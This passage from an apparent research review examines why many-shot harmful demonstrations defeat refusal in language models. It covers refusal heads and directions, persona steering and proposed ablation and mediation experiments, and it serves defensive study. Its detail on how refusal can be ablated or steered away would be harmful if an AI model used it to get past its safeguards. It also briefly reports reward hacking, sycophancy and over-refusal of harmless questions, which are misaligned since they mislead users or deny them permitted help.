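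Consistency training can also entrench bad behaviour. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), Africa and Mani applied it to models they had deliberately trained to misbehave. It suppressed some failures, such as reward hacking (gaming the measure of success), but amplified others, especially sycophancy.

### Heads whose removal cuts compliance

Gautam and colleagues also searched for the attention heads through which a wrapper makes a model comply. They first hypothesized that the wrapper draws attention away from the request. In three models, wrappers redirected attention by about the same amount whether the model complied or refused.

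They then removed attention heads entirely. They shortlisted the heads whose output changed most in size, used one set of prompts to find those whose removal reduced compliance, and tested the selected heads on other prompts. Removing the top heads reduced harmful compliance and kept behaviour on benign instructions close to normal. Scaling the same heads' outputs or slightly shifting their attention had weak and inconsistent effects.

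This result resembles one in Llama-2-7B-Chat, where removing the continuation heads also made an attack fail. But this experiment does not show that harmful compliance has its own heads, which a developer could train away. Its attacks were wrappers around a single request and contained no demonstrations, and its benign prompts tested whether the model followed instructions, not whether it learned from examples. The same heads might also carry information from demonstrations in ordinary few-shot tasks, and this experiment would not reveal it. The researchers call the removal a coarse edit. They ran it on models that had not yet received consistency training, so it also does not explain how that training works.

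### If the machinery is shared

If harmful and benign demonstrations pass through the same heads, training should leave those heads alone and strengthen the later decision to refuse.

Ackerman and Panickssery's results are compatible with such a change. So is the OLMo result, where preference optimisation stopped benign demonstrations from raising harmful compliance. A developer could aim for this change more deliberately by restricting the weight updates. Mahmoud and colleagues removed the part of each update that would have disturbed refusal. The same method could remove the part that would disturb learning from examples, if researchers first identified the subspace responsible for that learning.

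The refusal decision itself also needs to be hard to override. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) studied this in a one-billion-parameter version of OLMo. Refusals in training data tend to begin with the same few words. The updates that teach those words largely explain the resulting refusal direction, and they are so alike that they concentrate refusal in a small subspace. Training on refusals with varied openings spread the changes over more dimensions and made refusal harder to ablate. This training has not been tested against many-shot demonstrations.

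Strengthening the model's decision to refuse is likely to cause over-refusal. The model could refuse to answer harmless questions about sensitive subjects, or to sort abusive messages for a moderation team. MUSE, for example, tripled Llama's refusals of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones.

The choice would be wrong if the intercept rose after training but the slope stayed negative. Each added demonstration would still strengthen the learned pattern relative to the refusal signal, so a long enough prompt would eventually overcome refusal. A developer would then have to change how the model learns from harmful demonstrations, which could impair its learning from benign ones.

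### If a separate route suppresses refusal

On this view, a defence could protect the specific heads or directions that harmful demonstrations weaken. Several groups have built defences of this kind, though not to counter demonstrations.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) reports that jailbreaks reduce the contribution of the few heads on which refusal depends. The researchers' remedy, attention head-level dropout, silences heads at random while the model trains on refusals. Each head's output $O_h$ becomes

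$$\tilde{O}_h = \frac{m_h}{1-\beta}\,O_h$$

where $m_h$ is 0 with probability $\beta$ and 1 otherwise. The division keeps the average output the same. With $\beta = 0.5$, about half the heads are silent on each pass, so the model can't rely on any particular few and has to spread refusal over many. The researchers trained on 256 harmful instructions this way, and on ordinary instructions with no heads silenced.

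After the models were retrained with dropout and extra safety training, many more heads had to be ablated to get harmful replies. Four optimised attacks had drawn harmful replies from Llama-3-8B on 74 to 100 per cent of requests before retraining, and did so on at most 1.3 per cent afterwards. Qwen2-7B improved less, with one attack still succeeding 21 per cent of the time. Refusals of harmless requests barely changed, and Llama-3's general knowledge score fell from 65.0 to 63.8 per cent. These figures compare the retrained models with the originals, so they don't separate the effect of dropout from that of the extra safety training. None of the attacks used demonstrations, and no test measured in-context learning.

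Spreading refusal this way may have a drawback that the benchmarks would not measure. If every head learns to contribute to refusal, that includes the heads that carry task information from examples. Refusal and in-context learning would then overlap more than before, and it could be harder to later change one without the other.

Other methods protect directions. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), the researchers find a refusal direction, remove it from the model's hidden states during training, and make the model learn to refuse without it. This produces a new direction, and they repeat the process. After $k$ rounds, they replace each hidden state $h$ with

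$$h - Q_k Q_k^{\top} h$$

where the columns of $Q_k$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span all $k$ directions found so far. The aim is a model with several independent ways to refuse, so that an attack which suppresses one leaves the others working.

*Beyond Surface Alignment* describes a simpler version that randomly removes a single refusal direction during fine-tuning. In its tests, removing the direction too rarely gave the model too little training against attacks, and removing it too often made the model refuse far too much. Over-refusal is therefore the side effect to expect here as well, though it may not show up on questions that look harmless. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024) reports that models trained with its method refused at most 0.1 per cent of general knowledge questions, but few such questions look dangerous enough to trigger a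 refusal.

If the refusal signal stayed strong after many harmful demonstrations and the model complied anyway, a developer would know that the signal was the wrong thing to protect. This is a realistic possibility, because Chua and colleagues found that rewording a request could make a model answer while its refusal direction was still active, and many-shot jailbreaking might work the same way.

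### If persona inference does the work

On this view, the defence has to make it harder for evidence to shift the assistant's character. In Bigelow and colleagues' equation, the log-odds of a compliant persona after $N$ demonstrations, without steering, are $b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$. Training can lower the prior $b$ or lower $\gamma$, which sets how much each demonstration counts.

In the earlier example with $b = -6$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the persona takes over after 36 demonstrations. Doubling the prior log-odds $b$ to −12 or halving $\gamma$ to 0.5 moves that point to 144. But after 400 demonstrations the log-odds are 8 with the doubled prior and 4 with the halved $\gamma$, so lowering $\gamma$ gives better protection in long prompts. With $\gamma$ at zero, no number of demonstrations would change the log-odds.

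The difficulty is lowering $\gamma$ only for harmful characters. Gautam and colleagues have the most relevant evidence. Like Berczi and colleagues, they gave a model biographical facts about a character, in this case a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. They used consistency training to stop it from taking on the character's identity. Each of the 200 training pairs matched a question preceded by facts about Hitler with the answer the model gave to the same question without those facts. They then tested 24 harmful and 20 benign characters with 32 facts each. A judge model decided whether the model had taken on the identity, and scored its answers to two ethical questions from 0 to 100.

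| What the training kept consistent | Took on harmful identity | Alignment score, harmful characters | Took on benign identity | Alignment score, benign characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 93% | 11 | 97% | 90 |
| Output | 0% | 100 | 0% | 100 |
| Feed-forward states | 0% | 100 | 0% | 60 |
| Attention patterns | 49% | 49 | 52% | 98 |
| Residual stream | 39% | 69 | 49% | 96 |

After output-level training, the model stopped taking on any character, including Einstein and Rosa Parks. A version trained instead on facts about Gandhi gave identical results. The model had apparently learned not to adopt any persona from biographical facts. None of the four methods stopped harmful characters while still allowing benign ones. The perfect scores may reflect stock answers the model learned in training, because the researchers drew the training questions from a set of 19 that included the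 test questions.

On this view, the side effect is a loss of flexibility. The model would be less willing or less able to speak as a historical figure or to pick up a writer's voice from samples. Post-training already seems to cause a loss of this kind. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that the tuned models still used examples to perform a task well, but were worse at tasks where they had to adapt to what the examples showed, such as whose preferences to predict. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) reports that this loss grows with training pressure. Ackerman and Panickssery's model could have lost flexibility in this way and still passed the parity test, because a parity task has one right answer for everyone.

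Lu and colleagues avoid retraining by keeping activations within the assistant's usual range while the model runs. They estimated that range from 912,000 replies, some written as the default assistant and some in other roles. Unlike a change to the weights, this limit is easy to lift when a user legitimately wants role-play.

Training a character to withstand one kind of pressure can leave it more exposed to another. Gautam and colleagues trained Gemma to stay calm when users repeatedly rejected its answers. When facts about a harmful figure came before the question, the trained model's average alignment score was higher than the original's (62.5 against 52.6). When the same facts came after the question, the trained model's score was much lower (48.0 against 77.8). The researchers think the model had learned to respond cooperatively and treated the later facts as an instruction to play the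 figure.

The persona defence would be the wrong choice if harmful demonstrations still raised a model's compliance as steeply after it stopped adopting characters from facts about them. GPT-4.1 has shown the reverse, introducing itself as Voldemort and then declining to help silence journalists. If a model's identity can change without its compliance changing, the opposite may also be possible, and training that keeps its identity fixed would then not stop the attack.

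## Experiments that could settle the question

The three views imply different defences. To test directly which is right, researchers could run harmful and benign demonstrations through the same experiment in the same model.

### Matched materials

Harmful and benign demonstrations should match in number, length, chat format and breadth of topics. Dai and Patel came close with their harmless rewrites of harmful requests. They cut each demonstration in this harmless set to 1,500 characters, including the reply, to bring it closer in length to the harmful set. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, wrote pairs of harmful and benign requests by hand, matching each pair on topic, grammatical form and requested output. They studied role-play attacks, but the same pairing would work for demonstrations.

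Harmful demonstrations have to overcome the model's default of refusing, but harmless rewrites of them don't. A difference between the two could come from overcoming that default rather than from harm. The comparison therefore also needs a benign task that the model resists by default.

A good candidate is an experiment with swapped labels, in which the assistant in the demonstrations consistently calls positive reviews "negative" and negative ones "positive". Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tried this on eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Without examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct correctly labelled 90.4 per cent of the items in SST-2, a standard sentiment test. After eight swapped examples, it gave the swapped label 52.6 per cent of the time.

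Testing models of this size with 64 or 128 examples could show whether they can learn swapped labels, because guessing should keep the score near 50 per cent and learning should raise it well above that. Krishna Kumar concludes that they can't override the meaning of a label, but the paper's key measure is always zero. It counts only answers that match both the true label and the swapped one, which no answer can do. The 52.6 per cent is ambiguous too, because a model guessing between two labels would score about the same. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) gives some reason to expect learning, as it reports that all its models learned flipped labels on tasks that test understanding of a supplied text.

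One-word labels are much shorter than harmful replies. In a closer match, the user would ask for a summary of a review, and the assistant would summarise it as if the reviewer had held the opposite opinion. The reviews could cover films, restaurants, books and appliances.

| What comes before the final request | Confusion the control removes |
|---|---|
| Harmless rewrites of the harmful demonstrations | Mistaking the effect of a long run of helpful replies, or of their wording, for an effect of harm |
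| Swapped-label demonstrations | Mistaking the effort of overcoming any default for an effect of harm |
| A second benign task that the model resists | Mistaking the usual difference between two tasks for a difference between harmful and benign learning |
| Unrelated text of the same length | Mistaking an effect of prompt length for learning |
| Nothing | Mistaking a high starting rate for a strong effect |

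The unrelated text is there because of Kim and colleagues, who found that even meaningless filler could weaken refusal in some Llama models.

### Double dissociation

In neuropsychology, a double dissociation is a pair of injuries where one destroys ability A but spares B and the other does the reverse. To test for one in a language model, researchers would find the attention heads that matter most for learning from harmful demonstrations and those that matter most for learning from swapped labels, ablate each set in turn, and measure both abilities each time.

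The same procedure should be used to find the attention heads involved in harmful and in benign in-context learning. One option is to adapt the method of Todd and colleagues by taking each head's average output on prompts with demonstrations and inserting it into prompts where unrelated text replaces the demonstrations. Replacing harmful demonstrations with harmless rewrites would bias the search, because it would tend to miss heads that respond to both kinds of demonstration.

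Suppose 64 demonstrations raise both harmful compliance and swapped-label answers by 50 percentage points in the intact model. These figures are invented.

| Heads removed (invented figures) | Gain from harmful demonstrations | Gain from swapped-label demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Those for harmful demonstrations | 12 points | 45 points |
| Those for swapped labels | 44 points | 10 points |

Each ablation removes at least three-quarters of one gain and only about a tenth of the other, as expected if harmful demonstrations suppress refusal through a separate mechanism. If they work by ordinary in-context learning, all four figures should be low. If the 44 were 14, harmful demonstrations would seem to need the general learning heads as well as some heads of their own. That could happen because the model first learned from the demonstrations and the result then weakened refusal, or because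 harmful compliance was easier to disrupt.

The persona view predicts the pattern in the table for swapped labels, which involve no character. But for benign demonstrations of a character, such as a gloomy or boastful assistant, it predicts that removing the heads for harmful demonstrations would also damage the model's ability to pick up that character.

Yang and colleagues found that the attention heads for task learning vary between benign datasets, so researchers should first run the same test on two benign tasks as a baseline.

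In a worked example on harmless text, *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) separates attention heads that copy single tokens from heads that copy whole words by meaning. In Llama-2-7B, ablating the token-copying heads stopped the model copying nonsense strings but left translation intact, while ablating the word-copying heads made it worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms but not at verbatim copying. Two other models behaved similarly, though the result was less clear in Pythia-6.9B.

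Models could still copy ordinary English words after either ablation, because either kind of head can do it. Either kind might likewise be enough for harmful compliance. In that case neither ablation alone would reduce it, and researchers would have to remove both sets of heads together to test this.

An ablation can also look selective because it is milder than the one it is compared with. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), which tests whether comprehension and production are separable in language models, controls for this by measuring how far each ablation shifts the model's next-token probabilities. This measure of severity isn't biased toward either ability. The researchers still withdrew two of their statistics, one of them because a term shared by two scores explained the apparent link between them.

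The gain from demonstrations has a similar weakness, because it depends on the starting level. Compliance might rise from 10 to 70 per cent in the intact model. If removing a safety head raises the starting level to 60 per cent and the final level stays at 70, the gain falls from 60 points to 10, although the model may learn just as well. Olsson and colleagues saw the reverse in 2022, when ablating most heads in a small model seemed to improve in-context learning, apparently because damage to ordinary prediction left more for the context to contribute. Researchers should therefore report the starting level and the slope separately.

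### Vector exchange

The second design compares directions instead of heads. Researchers would build a function vector from harmful demonstrations, add it to a harmful request with no demonstrations, and see whether the model complies. They would also build a vector from the harmless rewrites and subtract it from the first to remove what the two share, such as the chat format.

Researchers could then compare the result with the refusal and persona directions. All the vectors should come from the same token position and layer, because both affect the directions, as Chua and colleagues note.

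Cosine similarity alone can mislead, because a vector can suppress refusal almost completely while barely pointing against the refusal direction. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, extracted a direction for a compliant persona from prompts that told the model how to behave. Its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was −0.18 in Llama-3.1-8B and −0.28 in Qwen2.5-7B, so about 3 and 8 per cent of its squared length lay along that direction. Adding it cut Llama's refusals of harmful requests from 97.4 to 1.6 per cent.

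Researchers should therefore also remove the parts of the harmful vector $v$ that lie along the known directions, and test what is left:

$$v' = v - QQ^{\top}v$$

Here the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the refusal and persona directions.

If the refusal view is right, $v'$ should have little effect, and the full vector should hardly change answers to harmless questions. If the persona view is right, the full vector should also change the model's answers to personality questionnaires, and removing the persona direction should undo most of the vector's effect. If $v'$ still produced harmful compliance, that would favour a learned task as the explanation, although it could also mean that the measured directions were incomplete.

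The control is a random vector of the same length, and Kwon shows why it is necessary. During an attack that supplied the first words of the reply, replacing the model's whole state at the start of the reply with its average state on harmful prompts restored refusal completely. Replacing it with the average state on benign prompts did the same, so the replacement had only disrupted the attack. Adding a single harmfulness direction instead restored refusal on 48 per cent of requests, compared with 14 per cent for random directions. The harmfulness direction therefore had a real effect, but nearly a third of the 48 per cent was not specific to harmfulness.

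### Path tests

A path test measures how much of the demonstrations' effect passes through a particular signal. Statisticians call such a signal a mediator. *Testing Full Mediation of Treatment Effects and the Identifiability of Causal Mechanisms* (2026) sets out the general definitions. Let $Y(d, M(d'))$ be the rate of harmful compliance when the prompt has demonstrations ($d=1$) or not ($d=0$), while the refusal signal $M$ takes the value it would have with demonstrations ($d'=1$) or without ($d'=0$). The total effect then splits in two:

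$$\underbrace{Y(1,M(1)) - Y(0,M(0))}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{Y(1,M(0)) - Y(0,M(0))}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{Y(1,M(1)) - Y(1,M(0))}_{\text{through refusal}}$$

In medicine, nobody can give a patient a treatment and hold the mediator at its untreated value. In a language model it is easy. Researchers record the strength $s_0$ of the refusal signal on a request without demonstrations, then add the demonstrations and reset each activation $h$ along the refusal direction $\hat{r}$:

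$$h \leftarrow h + (s_0 - \hat{r}^{\top}h)\,\hat{r}$$

Suppose, again with invented figures, that demonstrations raise compliance from 10 to 70 per cent, but only to 25 per cent when the refusal signal stays fixed. The total effect is 60 percentage points, of which 15 are direct and 45 come from the change in the refusal signal.

Researchers should hold the signal fixed during the early part of the reply as well as at the end of the prompt, because the model can attend to the demonstrations again each time it produces a token. In Kwon's experiments, restoring the harmfulness direction over the first half of the reply brought refusal back 42 per cent of the time, about as often as restoring it throughout (41 per cent). Restoring it over the second half did so only 6 per cent of the time.

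Holding one refusal direction fixed can also make an effect that runs through refusal look direct. Wollschläger and colleagues found several refusal directions, so demonstrations could weaken one while researchers hold another fixed. Researchers could instead replace the whole activation, as Chowdhury and colleagues did for role-play attacks. They took activations at the tokens that open the assistant's turn from a prompt missing part of the role-play and put them into a prompt that included it, which restored refusal. But a whole activation also carries the persona and any learned task, so this method will tend to overstate the role of refusal. Using both methods would give a range for that role.

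Even if harmful demonstrations work entirely by weakening refusal, ordinary in-context learning could be what weakens it. A second test would hold the outputs of the function-vector heads at the values they take without demonstrations and check whether the refusal signal still falls. The signal should stay high if the ordinary-learning view is right, but still fall if a pure refusal view is right. A third version of the test, for the persona view, would hold the persona direction fixed.

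Zhong and Li ran the closest existing test, using a steering vector instead of demonstrations. They added the compliant persona vector at layer 20 and then tried to restore refusal.

| Intervention in Llama-3.1-8B | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| None | 97.4% |
| Persona vector at layer 20 | 1.6% |
| Same, plus refusal direction at layer 14 | 2.6% |
| Same, plus refusal direction at layer 22 | 42.8% |
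| Same, with persona direction removed at layer 22 | 85.9% |
| Same, with a random direction removed at layer 22 | 1.6% |

They conclude that the persona controls whether the model expresses refusal in the late layers, after the refusal signal has formed. Their strongest figure, 96.8 per cent refusal when they removed the persona direction at layer 20, is less informative than it looks because the removal immediately undid the addition at the same layer. The failure of removal at layer 18 also reveals little, since it came before the addition. The main evidence is the result at layer 22, which supports a link from persona to refusal. Harmful demonstrations might or might not use that link.

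### Cross-training

In the fourth design, researchers train a model to resist one kind of demonstration and measure the slope for the other. Ackerman and Panickssery tested one direction by training a model against harmful demonstrations, and found that it could still learn a parity task. Researchers could test the reverse by training a model to keep using the true labels despite swapped-label demonstrations, then measuring the slope for harmful ones. A control model would get the same amount of training on ordinary conversations, because any fine-tuning might change the slopes.

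If training a model to resist swapped labels also flattened the harmful slope, that would be strong evidence of shared machinery, since the training would not have involved harm. A failure to transfer would be weaker evidence of separate machinery, because training can change one behaviour without changing another that uses the same attention heads. Under the persona view, training a model not to adopt benign characters should flatten the harmful slope, but training it to resist swapped labels should not.

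Repeating these tests at successive stages of training would show when any separation appears. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) did something similar for heads that help a model identify the intended meaning of an ambiguous word. It ablated those heads and control heads from the same layer at successive Pythia checkpoints, and compared each result with the intact model at the same checkpoint.

The base model is the most useful early stage for testing harmful demonstrations because it has had no refusal training. If harmful demonstrations raised its compliance as steeply as they do after later training stages, suppressed refusal could not be the main cause of the increase. Running the double dissociation on OLMo before and after preference optimisation would show whether that stage separated the effects of harmful and benign demonstrations inside the model or only in its output.

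### Standards of proof

A sham ablation removes randomly chosen heads to show how much damage comes from removing that many heads. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) removes the same number of random heads from each layer as the real ablation, which also controls for depth. A stricter sham also matches how much the real ablation disturbs the output. To test whether three particular heads in GPT-2 small mattered, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the real set in depth and output disturbance.

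Researchers should choose attention heads on one set of prompts and test them on another. Yin and Steinhardt scored function-vector heads on 26 tasks and measured the effects of ablation on 19 others. Chowdhury and colleagues fixed their settings on development requests before evaluating them on separate ones.

Scoring must separate refusal, coherent harmful compliance, and broken or irrelevant output, because counting only refusal phrases would treat gibberish as compliance. When Zhong and Li steered Llama towards compliance, 42.2 per cent of replies got past refusal and 56.2 per cent were degenerate. A widely used automatic score for harmfulness averaged only 7 per cent on the same replies, which would suggest the model had remained mostly safe.

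The result should hold in several model families. Before seeing the data, researchers should write down what would count against each view, including numerical thresholds. The thresholds given here are only examples.

| View | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Ordinary in-context learning | Removing the swapped-label heads destroys learning on a second benign task but leaves at least 80 per cent of the harmful gain |
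| Suppressed refusal | More than half of the harmful gain remains when all known refusal directions stay at their values without demonstrations |
| Persona | Holding the persona direction fixed leaves the harmful gain intact, and the harmful vector doesn't change answers to unrelated questions |

### When other parts compensate

These thresholds assume that an ablated function stays ablated, but Gong and colleagues show that other parts of a model can restore it. When a sentence mentions Mary and John and then describes John giving a drink to someone, GPT-2 small completes it with "Mary", and three attention heads help to write the name. Removing all three reduced the model's preference for the right name by only 0.28 from 2.57, about 11 per cent, because eight backup heads compensated. In a double dissociation, backups like these could make a shared mechanism look like two.

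Their method looks for heads that become important only after the main ones have gone. For a candidate head $u$ and a removed set $S$, the score is

$$\mathrm{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(\delta z_{u\mid S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta z_u)$$

where $\delta z_u$ is the change in the output when researchers remove $u$ from the intact model, $\delta z_{u\mid S}$ is the change when they remove it after $S$, and $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change. The score ranked a known backup head above another head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for ordinary single-head ablation. With the matched random sets in place of $S$, it managed only 40 per cent, so the backups are specific to the heads they replace. Applied here, researchers would remove the swapped-label heads, find their backups with this score, remove those too, and only then measure harmful compliance.

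Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that many apparent backups already oppose the main component in the intact model, and that removing this component ends their opposition rather than switching them on. They gradually varied the signal in a few key neurons, instead of deleting it, while four open models judged statements true or false. Of 81 downstream components, 68 responded in proportion to the signal, and 52 of those opposed it. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the responses at strengths in between fairly well, whereas a deletion would have shown only one point on each line.

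Both kinds of compensation may occur together. As *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed the first ten retrieval heads of Pythia-410M one at a time, the backup response grew and the suppression of copying by other heads fell almost to zero. Cutting only the retrieval heads' direct input to selected backup heads did not reproduce the backup response, so the backups seem to react to changes that reach them indirectly.

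The demonstration experiments should use graded interventions. Researchers could scale a head's output in steps between its value without demonstrations and its value with them, and plot harmful and benign learning against the scale. A shared mechanism is more plausible if both fall together along the whole range than if one falls while the other stays level until the last step.

### When a function is spread over many heads

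Attention heads may be the wrong unit to study if each one does a small part of several tasks. Sparse features are a finer unit, found by a second network called a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features. In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) used such features to break down the task vectors of Gemma-1 2B. Some features detected which task the examples showed, and others carried it out. Disabling the detection features also disabled the execution features. Most execution features helped with only one task, but tasks that translate into English shared one.

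The same analysis could show whether harmful and swapped-label demonstrations activate the same detection features and then diverge, even when both pass through the same heads. It would need features trained on chat conversations, since Kharlapenko and colleagues used simple word pairs.

Attribution graphs go further and trace how one feature influences the next, all the way to the output. Open-source software can build them. Their main limit for this question is that they freeze attention, as *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes. They can trace the information that heads carry from the demonstrations, but they can't show why the heads attended to them. If harmful demonstrations work by drawing attention away from the request, as Hu and colleagues suggest, a graph could miss the cause.

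An early study of jailbreaks shows that the method needs much more development. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) compared graphs for 30 pairs of clean and attack prompts in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Only four attacks succeeded, and removing the top three features stopped none of them. They infer that the mechanism is spread over many pathways. But four cases are very few, and the features covered only the feed-forward blocks, so attention heads that carried the attack would not have appeared as separate parts of the graph. The clean prompts were also on different subjects, such as baking a cake, so the comparison mixes the effect of an attack with the effect of changing the subject.

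### What researchers can run today

Double dissociation, vector exchange and path tests need only a model's weights, so researchers can run them on open models now. Zhong and Li did all their experiments on a single graphics card. The model must respond to harmful demonstrations, which makes Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-31B better subjects than GPT-OSS-20B. Long prompts take more compute, so a study might use 16 or 32 demonstrations to search for heads and 128 to confirm the result.

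Cross-training is also feasible on open models, since Ackerman and Panickssery fine-tuned one with 8 billion parameters. Repeating the tests across training stages is harder, because for most model families it would require checkpoints that only the developer has. OLMo's published versions make it possible. Pythia has many checkpoints from pre-training, but its developers did not train it to refuse. For closed models, even the ablations would require the developer's cooperation.
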